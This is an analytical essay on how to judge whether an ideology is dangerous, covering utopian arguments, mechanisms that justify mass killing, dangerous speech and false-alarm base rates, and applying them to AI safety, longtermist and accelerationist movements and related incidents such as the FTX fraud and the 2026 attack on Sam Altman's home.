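An ideology may be dangerous because it makes its adherents more likely to attack people. It may also be dangerous because it would do harm as government policy, even if its adherents are peaceful. British officials' faith in free markets made the Irish famine of the 1840s worse, although they were not trying to kill anyone. An ideology may also endanger its own adherents. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American religious group that expected a spacecraft to take them away, killed themselves without harming anyone else.

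Evidence for one of these dangers is seldom evidence for another. Lifton's criteria for thought reform can help show that a group harms its members, but not whether a law it favours would be disastrous. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI will cause deaths is a prediction about the effects of a policy, so checking it would mean estimating what faster AI would do for medicine and safety. Torres, whom Brennan quotes calling the TESCREAL ideologies "profoundly dangerous", also fears that believers would harm living people to reach their goals. To assess that risk, one would have to know what kinds of belief have led people to violence before.

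### Four accounts of what makes an ideology bad

Buchanan and Levinson distinguish four accounts of what makes an ideology bad. The simplest is that an ideology is bad because it contains false claims that people believe. This account is too broad, because every ideology is a simplified map of society that leaves something out or gets something wrong. Overestimating how much voters know is a mistake, but it is hardly comparable to racism. A defender of this account could add that the false beliefs must contribute to an injustice, but would then need a moral standard as well as a factual one.

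On another account, an ideology is objectionable if its adherents commit epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wrongs that people suffer as knowers. A court may disbelieve a witness because she is a woman. People may also lack a concept they need to make sense of their own experience, as women did before the term "sexual harassment" existed.

An ideology may also be bad because it frustrates people's interests, which means setting them back without justification. A fair tax sets back a taxpayer's interests but doesn't frustrate them. It is hard to decide what people's interests are. Some theorists count only the interests that the ideology teaches people to have, so they can criticise capitalism for promising freedom and failing to deliver it. This avoids imposing the critic's values on anyone, but it gives no ground for objecting to a sexist society in which women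 have learned to want nothing that it denies them. Other theorists appeal to "real" interests, such as the interests people would recognise if they could reflect under good conditions. These theorists can object to the sexist society, but they must defend their theory of what people really need.

On the remaining account, an ideology is dangerous if it helps some people dominate others. For example, a lord may have authority over a serf only because both believe in it. Some philosophers add that a social system can dominate people even when no individual does.

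Accounts based on epistemic injustice, frustrated interests or domination are better suited to judging a policy than to predicting an attack, because these harms mostly arise when many people live by an ideology. Buchanan and Levinson also stress that ideologies can do good. People who share a strong moral commitment may act together against an injustice when each would otherwise have left the risks to others.

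### The utopian argument

The best-known argument that an ideology will lead to violence concerns utopias. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that people who plan an ideal society have no rational way to settle disagreements about it, and so tend to settle them by force. He wanted reformers to fight particular evils instead. Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, blamed the belief that all good things fit together in one perfect arrangement, because anyone who believed this might think no sacrifice too great to achieve it. Norman Cohn's *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) describes earlier examples, including the Anabaptists who seized the German city of Münster in 1534, proclaimed it the New Jerusalem and executed dissenters.

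The psychologist Steven Pinker stated the argument in arithmetical terms in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). If a perfect world would be infinitely good, any sacrifice to reach it is justified, and anyone who knowingly opposes it must be infinitely evil. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres applies the argument to longtermism, asking "what exactly is off the table" if the end is paradise and ends can justify means.

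The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The goal has infinite or nearly infinite value.
2. A valuable enough end justifies any means.
3. Some people stand in the way of the goal.
4. Therefore nothing that believers might do to those people is ruled out.

Some of Bostrom's figures show how this might work for longtermists. He conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth if humanity survived. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save ten million lives on average (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁷). A person who accepted this calculation and the second premise might conclude that it was right to kill a million people to achieve that reduction.

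Berlin would reject the first premise, since he thought that human values conflict and no perfect world is possible. But his objection doesn't apply to Bostrom's figures, which require only a great many ordinary lives. A better objection is that the calculation assumes the killing would lower the risk. If it were equally likely to raise the risk by the same amount, the two effects would cancel out, and a million people would die for no expected benefit. Brennan argues that war and political instability make dangerous AI races and engineered pandemics more likely, so what is bad for people now is usually bad for their descendants too. Most Christians and Muslims also hope for something they consider infinitely valuable, eternal life, but hardly any of them kill for it, partly because their religions forbid murder.

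Leading longtermists reject the second premise. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* that naive calculations that favour a harmful act are almost never correct in practice, and that such an act is plausibly wrong even if it would have the best outcome. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord warns readers never to feel licensed to do whatever it takes. Philosophers use the term "side constraint" for a rule that limits what one may do for any goal, however good.

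Longtermists also appeal to moral uncertainty, arguing that people should give some weight to several ethical theories because nobody knows which is right. But how much protection this gives depends on how people combine the theories. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident in a theory on which murdering one person is as bad as losing 1,000 lives, and 10 per cent confident in a theory on which only the total number of lives counts. If a murder would save ten million future lives, the less credible theory contributes 1,000,000 in favour of it (0.1 × 10,000,000) and the more credible one only 900 against it (0.9 × 1,000). The theory with the larger numbers wins even though the person thinks it is probably wrong. Bostrom has suggested avoiding this with an imaginary parliament, in which each theory gets seats in proportion to its credibility and can't win merely because it assigns higher stakes.

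A critic can fairly reply that side constraints may not hold either. Many philosophers who believe in rights would allow violating a right to prevent a catastrophe, and human extinction would be the largest of all. Writing a constraint into a book also doesn't guarantee that readers will respect it under pressure.

Brennan replies that Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. Yudkowsky has argued that it would be better to torture one person than to let specks of dust irritate the eyes of more people than there are atoms in the universe. This sounds monstrous, but philosophers of every school discuss such cases to find out where moral principles and intuitions conflict. Another example is whether to lie to a Nazi who asks about the Jews in the basement. Arguments for killing people to reduce a risk by a minuscule amount are called "Pascal's muggings", and longtermist philosophers generally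 treat them as paradoxes to solve. Effective altruists talk of "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to a horrifying conclusion. Brennan thinks this is sensible because a person who becomes convinced that a genocide is justified is far more likely to have made a mistake than to be right.

Brennan helps Torres's case by conceding that rationalists and effective altruists act on philosophical conclusions that most ethicists only discuss in the classroom, "and there, of course, comes the danger". Brennan also concedes that they find it hard to say on what principle they stop following an argument. So the second premise describes a temptation for some longtermists, not a doctrine they all accept.

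The third premise is too weak to support the argument. Robert Owen's followers in the nineteenth century also wanted to remake society, and they tried to do it by founding model villages. To justify violence against an opponent, a believer must also think that persuading, outvoting or avoiding the opponent is hopeless and that violence would work. People without a utopian goal can reason this way too. A government that threatens to destroy foreign cities with nuclear weapons also believes that a great enough end, the survival of the nation, can justify terrible means.

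### Six ways to make killing look right

The utopian argument shows how a philosopher might justify a massacre, while Leader Maynard studies how the people who carried out massacres justified them. He draws on earlier research and documents to identify six "justificatory mechanisms", recurring ways in which an ideology makes violence look permissible or required.

- **Dehumanisation.** Killers think of their victims as less than human. General von Trotha, who commanded the German forces in the genocide of the Herero in southern Africa, said that nobody could wage war humanely "against nonhumans".
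- **Guilt-attribution.** They blame a whole group for crimes or misfortunes. Hutu killers in Rwanda recalled thinking that all Tutsis were at fault for their troubles.
- **Threat-construction.** They see harmless civilians as dangerous, so that killing them looks like self-defence. In Indonesia, Suharto's anticommunist campaign targeted "gangs of security disruptors".
- **Deagentification.** They attribute the deaths to irresistible forces, not to anyone's decision. Martin Bormann, a leading Nazi, said that the Nazis merely wished to adapt their people to the laws of nature.
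- **Virtuetalk.** They praise killing as duty or toughness and despise pity as weakness. An appeal to Bolsheviks urged them to throw their "bourgeois humanitarianism out of the window".
- **Future-bias.** They weigh certain deaths now against enormous future benefits without allowing for the chance that the benefits will never come. A Soviet citizen recalled being ready for any sacrifice because the Five Year Plans were going to create a communist society.

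These ideas may give people a motive to kill, make killing seem permissible, or ease their consciences afterwards. The last effect matters because most massacres are long campaigns, and killers overcome by guilt might refuse to continue. Leader Maynard presents the list as an illustration and doesn't think every atrocity needs all six.

Future-bias is the mistake of justifying present harm by a future benefit without accounting for the chance that the benefit never comes. The utopian argument is a version of it in which the benefit is a perfect society. A general who sacrifices a village for a victory he only hopes for makes the same mistake as a revolutionary who sacrifices people for a utopia. Longtermists avoid it when they multiply a future benefit by an honest estimate of its probability, though they may be fooling themselves if they invented the estimate.

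Dehumanisation is the best-known mechanism and one of the hardest to identify. Phillips found that people tend to deny that someone evil is a "true human". The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that on this measure any serious moral criticism would count as dehumanisation. Other critics point out that killers' attitudes to their victims vary widely. Storch (2025) replies by using Leader Maynard's broad conception of ideology to treat dehumanisation as a process that differs from person to person. That may keep the concept useful for historians, but it makes dehumanisation harder to detect in a manifesto.

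### Why fear matters more than fanaticism

Leader Maynard's *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022) places Popper and Berlin in a tradition that traced mass killing to extraordinary goals and hatreds. He argues that ordinary ideas about security matter more. His main cases are Stalin's repression, the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities, the atrocities of the Guatemalan civil war and the Rwandan genocide. The people responsible had very different visions of society, but they all used familiar ideas about enemies, crime, loyalty and military necessity in an extreme form.

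The bombing fits the utopian argument least well, because the British and American governments were not trying to create a perfect world. In his doctoral thesis, *Ideologies and Mass Violence*, Leader Maynard (2014) had already applied the six mechanisms to the bombing and placed future-bias and the promise of saving lives at the core of its justification.

The danger was sometimes real, but ideology determined how leaders responded to it. During the First World War, Ottoman leaders feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia. The vast majority of Armenians did not, and the government could have protected itself in less extreme ways. Other European empires worried about their own minorities without trying to annihilate them. Leader Maynard attributes the difference to what Ottoman leaders believed about Armenians and security.

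Few of those who kill are fanatics. Some half believe the justifications, some want promotion, and some go along because everyone else does. Once an ideology is part of a country's laws, army and official language, it can guide even people who privately reject it. Its danger therefore depends more on whether hardliners control an institution that can use force than on how many people truly believe in it. States have killed far more civilians than rebels or terrorists have.

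This explanation fits the evidence better than the utopian one, but Leader Maynard's four main cases all ended in mass killing, so they can't show how often the same ideas about security circulate without bloodshed. Utopian goals may also help determine who counts as an enemy. A revolutionary who wants to abolish private trade has a reason that a conservative general lacks to see shopkeepers as a threat. Leader Maynard accepts that what people want to secure depends on their wider political vision.

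### Judging speech before the violence

To prevent killing, people need to recognise dangerous ideas in advance. *Dangerous Speech and Dangerous Ideology* (Leader Maynard and Benesch, 2016) combines Leader Maynard's account of ideology with Susan Benesch's work on speech in a single model for people who monitor the risk of atrocities. Benesch founded the Dangerous Speech Project, which defines dangerous speech as any expression that can increase the risk that its audience will condone or take part in violence against another group.

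The hallmarks of such speech listed in *Dangerous Speech*, the project's practical guide, overlap with the six mechanisms. They include dehumanisation, doubts about the loyalty of the speaker's own side, and "accusation in a mirror", which means accusing the victims of planning the kind of attack one's own side will make on them. But Benesch says in an interview, The Markup's *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech* (2023), that nobody can make a list of dangerous words. An analyst must consider the message together with the speaker, the audience, the historical context and the medium. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016) points out that a false rumour of an attack may cause violence even if the person who repeats it only wants to warn people.

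Some evidence suggests that the medium matters. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan districts with good and poor reception of RTLM, a radio station that broadcast hatred of Tutsis during the genocide. A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage, a typical amount of variation between districts, raised participation in the violence by 12 to 13 per cent, according to *Dr Jonathan Leader Maynard writes on the difference between hate speech*, from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. The effect is substantial, but it implies that much of the violence had other causes.

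Saucier and Akers (2018), in *Democidal Thinking*, started from cases of mass killing and looked for what the perpetrators' rhetoric had in common. They chose 20 cases from the past 225 years, from the French Reign of Terror to Bosnia, and collected about 157,000 words of material, mostly statements by the leaders responsible. Twenty themes occurred in at least half of the cases, including dehumanisation, talk of purity, internal enemies, conspiracy, revenge, and the belief that a person's group determines what that person is like. Nine cases had all ten of the most common themes.

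The twenty themes include "threat of annihilation of our people", as Leader Maynard's account would predict. The absence of a perfect future society from the list counts somewhat against the utopian argument.

Saucier and Akers also examined four leaders or governments that came to power with grievances and did not take revenge: Nelson Mandela's African National Congress, Lech Wałęsa's circle in Poland, Corazon Aquino's government in the Philippines, and George Washington and other American revolutionaries. They found very few of the themes, though Washington had called the Iroquois "wolves" during the war. The comparison was a good idea, but ordinary politicians in an angry election would be a harder test, because leaders famous for reconciliation are the easiest to distinguish from leaders like Stalin. The researchers also knew which leaders had gone on to kill when they read the statements,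 which may have affected what they noticed. They say nobody knows how common the themes are in everyday politics. *Mapping threats from terrorists and tyrants*, a British Academy article, proposes a statistical alternative for forecasting violence from the language of manifestos and authoritarian leaders.

### Berger's definition of extremism

Many governments and scholars use the word "extremist" for views far from the mainstream or hostile to the state. In 2015, for example, the British government defined extremism as opposition to "fundamental British values". Berger (2024) objects in *The Social Construction of Extremism* that such definitions label most dissent extremist and excuse anyone who already holds power. Under these definitions, a party that preaches persecution would stop being extremist once it controlled the country.

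Other scholars define extremists by their rigid or simple thinking. Berger replies that people hold many harmless beliefs rigidly, such as the belief that murder is wrong. Martin Luther King and the conservative senator Barry Goldwater both accepted the label "extremist" as a compliment to their convictions, but grouping them together for that reason would be strange.

Berger defines extremism as the belief that one's own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another group, the "out-group". The word "never" separates extremists from citizens of a country at war, who need to fight their enemy for now but can imagine living beside it in peace. The definition's main advantage is that it applies equally to rulers and rebels. But Berger includes conflict that is only rhetorical, so someone can be an extremist by his definition without being likely to hurt anybody.

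The criteria differ in what they treat as evidence and in the danger they concern:

| Criterion | Evidence of danger | Kind of danger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Adherents believe false claims | None in particular | Every ideology simplifies |
| Buchanan and Levinson's accounts based on injustice, interests and domination | People lose credibility, opportunities or freedom | Harmful policies and institutions | Critics must first agree on what is just |
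| Utopian argument | A near-infinite goal, permissive ethics and opponents in the way | Violence | Many killers have no utopia |
| Leader Maynard's six mechanisms | Ideas that make killing look right | Violence against civilians | Milder versions occur in ordinary politics |
| Dangerous speech | Message, speaker, audience, context and medium together | Violence between groups | Each case needs expert judgement |
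| Saucier and Akers's themes | Most of 20 themes in leaders' rhetoric | Mass killing, mainly by governments | Nobody knows the rate of false alarms |
| Berger's definition | A permanent need for hostility to an out-group | Hostile action of any kind | It covers insults as well as massacres |
| Lifton's marks | Control over members' lives and thoughts | Harm to members | Some marks are common in harmless groups |

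### Why most alarms are false

Mass violence is rare, which limits what any of these criteria can show. According to a seminar report from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, ordinary hate speech occurs every day around the world but seldom leads to violence. The same is surely true of most beliefs that resemble those of mass killers.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 movements turn to mass violence, and that a criterion flags 90 per cent of them, which would be very good, but also wrongly flags 20 per cent of the peaceful ones.

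| Invented figures | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to mass violence | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Stay peaceful | 198 | 792 | 990 |
| Total | 207 | 793 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 207 flagged movements, or about 4 per cent, turn violent, so someone who called every flagged movement dangerous would be wrong about the other 96 per cent. This happens because peaceful movements are so much more common than violent ones that they make up most of those flagged, even though only 20 per cent of them are flagged, compared with 90 per cent of violent movements.

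The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The test flags 90 per cent of violent movements and 20 per cent of peaceful ones, so the ratio for a flag is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5. Before the test, the odds that a movement would turn violent were 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Multiplying by 4.5 gives odds of 1 to 22, which is again a probability of about 4 per cent.

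The flag raises the probability that a movement will turn violent from 1 per cent to about 4, while only 1 of the 793 unflagged movements turns violent. That may justify watching a flagged movement more closely, but it is a very poor reason to ban it.

If the criterion wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of peaceful movements, about 31 per cent of the movements it flagged would be flagged correctly (9 out of roughly 29). Applying a second criterion would also help, but only if it measured something different. Several lists include dehumanisation, so a movement that meets a criterion on three of them may be meeting the same one each time, which is only one piece of evidence.

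Circumstances can matter as much as beliefs. In a country on the edge of civil war, perhaps 100 of 1,000 movements would turn violent. The original criterion would then flag 90 of those and 180 peaceful ones, so a third of the movements it flagged would turn violent. This is a mathematical reason to consider context, as Benesch does, since a movement using the same slogan can be much more likely to turn violent in one country than in another.

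### Abolitionism as a hard case

The criteria should also work for a movement that was right. American abolitionists believed that slavery was a monstrous sin the country had to end at once. Most relied on speeches, petitions and newspapers, and William Lloyd Garrison, the best known of them, rejected violence. But John Brown and his followers killed five pro-slavery settlers in Kansas in 1856, and three years later he raided a federal arsenal at Harpers Ferry to try to start a slave revolt.

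The utopian argument fits Brown fairly well. He thought ending slavery was worth almost any sacrifice, and slaveholders stood in the way. Garrison held much the same view of slavery and its defenders but refused to kill for the cause. The two men differed on the second premise, about means, rather than in the size of their goal.

Abolitionists also used several of Leader Maynard's mechanisms. They accused slaveholders of terrible crimes, warned that a "Slave Power" was conspiring to control the government, and in some cases praised Brown as a hero. Brown wrote before his execution that only blood would purge the country's crimes, as if nobody could choose another way. But slaveholders were guilty of terrible crimes and did have great power over the government, so an analyst who only counts accusations of guilt and warnings of danger will flag people who are telling the truth. To judge abolitionists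 fairly, an analyst must ask whether their accusations were accurate and whether they extended to people who had done nothing wrong.

Saucier and Akers's themes give a better result. Abolitionists spoke of purity, conspiracy and a stark choice between good and evil, but few of them endorsed racial hierarchy, hatred of foreigners or claims to territory. Slavery's defenders fit more of the themes. They thought that Black people were naturally inferior and uncivilised, feared subversion, and warned that emancipation would end in the slaughter of white people.

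Berger's definition separates the two sides most clearly. Slaveholders could leave the abolitionists' out-group by freeing the people they held, and the abolitionists would then have no need for hostility. Defenders of slavery thought that white society depended permanently on keeping Black people enslaved. Berger includes them among his case studies as "status quo extremism", although they governed half the country. But his definition probably doesn't count Brown as an extremist, even though Brown killed people, because his fight would have ended when slavery did.

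Buchanan and Levinson's distinction between setting back interests and frustrating them explains why abolition was not unjust to slaveholders. They lost a great deal of money, but they had no right to it. A slaveholder would have claimed that right and used the same distinction to condemn the abolitionists, so nobody can apply the distinction without first deciding who is right about slavery.

In 1859, someone who looked only for people likely to start new violence would have had good reason to watch John Brown's admirers, but might have overlooked the planters, who didn't need to start any because the law already let them whip and sell people. Abolitionism raised the risk of bloodshed, but that was not a good enough reason to oppose it.

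## Testing AI movements against the criteria of danger

Critics who call AI movements dangerous usually quote a handful of alarming passages. Context makes some of these look better and others worse. But even a passage that does justify violence is only weak evidence that anyone will act on it, so critics also have to look at what members of the movements have done.

### Bostrom on tiny reductions in risk

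In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom uses his estimate of 10¹⁶ future people to calculate that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸). He says that with his larger estimates of the future population, one might argue that even the tiniest reduction is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain.

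Bostrom's passage looks like future-bias, though he allows for the chance that the benefit never comes. He compares two good things and doesn't propose to sacrifice anyone. He calls the priority of existential risk a rule of thumb, because there are other moral ends. The passage contains no enemies, collective guilt or contempt. Its weakness is that nobody can measure a change in existential risk of a millionth of a percentage point, so a reader can choose a number that justifies the project they want.

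Brennan replies that hardly anyone lives by such numbers, and that large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people.

Bostrom's less famous advice about states is more troubling. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, he recommended staying ready to act pre-emptively as a last resort, even if this violated a country's sovereignty. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagined a government fitting everyone with a "freedom tag" that recorded what they did. He offered this as a possible response if a technology ever let small groups destroy civilisation, not as a plan for the present. Both passages are about security, which Leader Maynard thinks explains mass killing better than utopia does.

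### Yudkowsky on air strikes

In March 2023, Yudkowsky published an essay in *Time* called *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wanted governments to close all large AI training facilities, with no exceptions for their own armed forces, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that countries should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

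Yudkowsky's sentence about air strikes concerns a country outside the agreement, so he was also proposing to bomb states that had never agreed to anything. This is more aggressive than enforcing a treaty, which is how his defenders usually describe his proposal.

Threat-construction, in which killers see harmless civilians as dangerous, is the mechanism that fits best, but it fits only in part because Yudkowsky thinks the machine is dangerous and has nothing against the people in the data centre. If his forecast about superintelligence is right, the threat is real and the strike is self-defence, but if the forecast is wrong, the threat is imaginary and the strike kills people needlessly. The passage isn't extremist by Berger's definition, because a country stops being a target as soon as it closes its data centre.

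Yudkowsky replies to critics that he wants states to use force predictably, so that anyone can avoid it by complying. He says private violence would be wrong and useless. Brennan adds that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, for instance when NATO decided to help Ukraine. Brennan also doubts that the moratorium Torres favours could work without some threat of force.

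Such strikes have precedents. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But Yudkowsky's proposal is much riskier because, unlike Iraq and Iran, the countries most able to build a superintelligence have nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Andreessen on murder

Andreessen's manifesto treats deaths that faster AI development would have prevented as a form of murder. This is guilt-attribution, which means blaming a whole group for crimes or misfortunes. The group here would include safety researchers, regulators and anyone who votes for them. A regulator who delays an untested drug may cause deaths, but murder requires an intention to kill. Someone who took the word "murder" literally could conclude that force against regulators was justified to defend innocent people.

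Andreessen limits the accusation by writing that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. The manifesto's most violent sentence calls for technology to be a "violent assault on the forces of the unknown". He adapted it from a line by the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, and its target is not something anyone can physically attack. A defender can also say that Andreessen has pointed out a real harm, since people die while waiting for treatments.

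Beff Jezos and bayeslord appeal to physics, which brings them closer to deagentification, the habit of attributing deaths to irresistible forces. But they have no deaths to explain away. Their readers are more likely to learn not to feel responsible for accidents than to learn to attack anyone.

### The successionists

A man told Jasmine Sun he feared "the monkeys" would still be in charge, using dehumanising language about the whole human race, including himself. He did not propose hurting anyone, and neither did another influential person Sun described to Qureshi, who said he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

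Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for an inevitable succession from humanity to AI and not fear it. Describing the succession as inevitable is another example of deagentification. Sutton would answer that he thinks of AIs as humanity's offspring and favours cooperating with them, which is very different from wanting people dead.

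Unlike ordinary political movements, successionists belittle a group that includes themselves, humanity. Dehumanisation is dangerous mainly because it lets one group of people attack another. The danger here is instead that someone who controls a powerful AI system and doesn't much mind whether humans stay in charge will take fewer precautions. Sun thinks these views make it harder to agree on safety policy, but she has not traced any company's decision to them.

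### Whether longtermists care less about the living

*Caring for present and future generations alike* (2024), by the psychologists Stylianos Syropoulos, Kyle Fiore Law and Liane Young, compared people's agreement with longtermism to their moral concern for others at different social distances, in the present and in the future. Those who agreed more with longtermism tended to care more about distant people in both periods. They did not care less about living people, as critics often suspect of those who care about trillions of future people.

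This counts against the idea that longtermists are cold, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, who also worry about priorities. Suppose an ordinary person rates their concern for living strangers at 6 out of 10 and for future strangers at 3, while a longtermist rates both at 7. If each divides £900 in proportion to these ratings, the ordinary person gives £600 to the living and the longtermist gives only £450, despite caring more about them. The longtermist would have to give £1,200 in total for the living to get £600. Agreeing with a statement in a survey is also much easier than spending a career on existential risk, so the result may not hold for the movement's leaders.

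Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied such priorities more directly in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 members of the British and American public and British students. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They then judged whether the loss was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. In the main British sample, only about 23 per cent thought the step from 80 per cent to extinction was the greater loss. The figure rose to about 77 per cent when the researchers said that humanity would otherwise have a utopian future.

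So the promise of utopia can change how ordinary people weigh billions of deaths, as Popper and Berlin would have expected. But the participants only ranked disasters, and the study gives no reason to think they would have agreed to cause one.

### The FTX fraud

Of the four cases of conduct, the FTX fraud has the clearest legal outcome. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. New Humanist reports that the court sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024 and ordered him to surrender $11 billion. He appealed, but was still in prison when Torres wrote about him in September 2026.

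Bankman-Fried was a product of effective altruism. According to Torres, he worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism before going into cryptocurrency. Two senior colleagues who pleaded guilty, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, were also effective altruists.

Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and didn't think that rules against lying and stealing fitted into that philosophy. His attitude to risk was similar. In 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to play it repeatedly, with a caveat about how the new worlds would interact. Someone who looks only at the average outcome would keep playing, because each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02 (0.51 × 2). After ten rounds the expected number is about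 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent.

This is good evidence that his reasoning was reckless, and some evidence that it helped him justify stealing. It isn't conclusive, because he later said that his talk of ethics had largely been a front, and many people commit fraud without any moral theory.

Torres blames effective altruism itself for Bankman-Fried's fraud, because MacAskill had argued that it could be right to work for what he called "immoral organizations" and give the money away. Brennan answers that 80,000 Hours consistently advised against harmful careers, that the trading firm where Bankman-Fried started was at worst useless, and that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud. Advising someone to take a dubious job is very different from telling him to steal his customers' deposits. But the movement's leaders had less excuse than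 Brennan's reply suggests, since *Time* reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned several of them about Bankman-Fried years earlier.

A fraud against customers doesn't fit any of the three usual meanings of "dangerous": violence by adherents, harmful policy, or harm to the adherents themselves. But it shows that believing good ends can justify almost any means is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one.

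### The killings linked to the Zizians

The authorities link six deaths to the Zizians, including those of two of the group's associates. In November 2022, Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, shot and killed Emma Borhanian, an associate of the group, during an attack in which his tenants stabbed him with a sword. Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another associate, were shot dead at home in Pennsylvania that December. In January 2025, someone stabbed Lind to death. Three days later, a traffic stop in Vermont ended in a gunfight that killed David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, who belonged to the group.

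Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with Lind's murder and Teresa Youngblut with Maland's. In August 2025, the federal government said it would seek the death penalty for Youngblut, who pleaded not guilty. By the end of that year, nobody had been charged with killing the Zajkos. The charges are unproven, so it is too early to conclude that the deaths were part of a shared plan.

Jack LaSota, who blogged as Ziz and gave the group its name, wrote about AI catastrophe, animal rights and a decision theory under which one should never give in to threats. Someone who follows that theory rigidly may fight when others would back down. But the alleged motives are more ordinary. Lind was in a rent dispute with his tenants and was due to testify against his attackers, and prosecutors say Snyder killed him to prevent his testimony. None of the victims was an AI researcher or executive.

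The group came out of the rationalist community. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, barred LaSota after a protest at one of its events in 2019, and rationalists had posted warnings about the group well before the killings of 2025. The case is strong evidence that a small, isolated group at the edge of that community became dangerous, but much weaker evidence about the thousands of people who read the same websites and didn't join it.

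### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the doors with a chair and threatened to kill anyone inside. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) lists the federal charges as attempted destruction of property by explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. In July, a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August.

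The evidence for an ideological motive is substantial. Police say he was carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning", which advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors and listed names and addresses. Court filings say he warned of "impending extinction". KRDO reports that he had also talked online about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare. If the document is his, it shows both threat-construction and guilt-attribution. Unlike the texts by Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Andreessen and Sutton, it advocates murder. It also treats the people who build AI as the enemy, whereas Yudkowsky sees the machine as the threat.

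His lawyer, however, says he had advocated peaceful measures against AI and was in acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Both explanations could be true, since psychosis might explain why he attacked anyone and his beliefs about AI might explain why he chose Altman.

He had slight links to two organised groups. One was PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. According to its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but a moderator warned him about one that seemed ambiguous. PauseAI says he had no role, attended no events and got no support. The other group, Stop AI, has blocked OpenAI's entrances in protest. It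 says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone said it would. Both groups condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder.

*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had called the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. They considered her a possible accomplice, though the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

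The investor Garry Tan nevertheless calls the suspect a PauseAI member, though joining an open chat server isn't membership in any useful sense. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, Tan describes the attack as the predictable endpoint of an ideology backed by billions of dollars. This is a mild case of guilt-attribution, because he blames a movement's peaceful members for what one man allegedly did.

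Sam Kirchner is better evidence against organised activism, because he co-founded Stop AI. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he suggested abandoning nonviolence, and then disappeared. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at its offices. He was still missing the following April. Stop AI had removed him, and Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says she had earlier thrown him and his co-founder out of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law.

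### The shooting in Indianapolis

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city-county councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were inside but unhurt. Wu's *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician who found ‘No data centers’* reports that Gibson had backed a plan to build a data centre in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighbourhood. A city commission had approved the rezoning by six votes to two the week before, while residents booed.

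Police called the shooting targeted and the FBI joined the investigation, but neither named a suspect in the days that followed. The note is therefore nearly all the evidence about motive, and there is no established link to any organisation. The residents objected to pollution in a neighbourhood that had already suffered from a lead facility. Their objections had nothing to do with superintelligence, so it is a mistake to count this shooting as violence by the AI safety movement.

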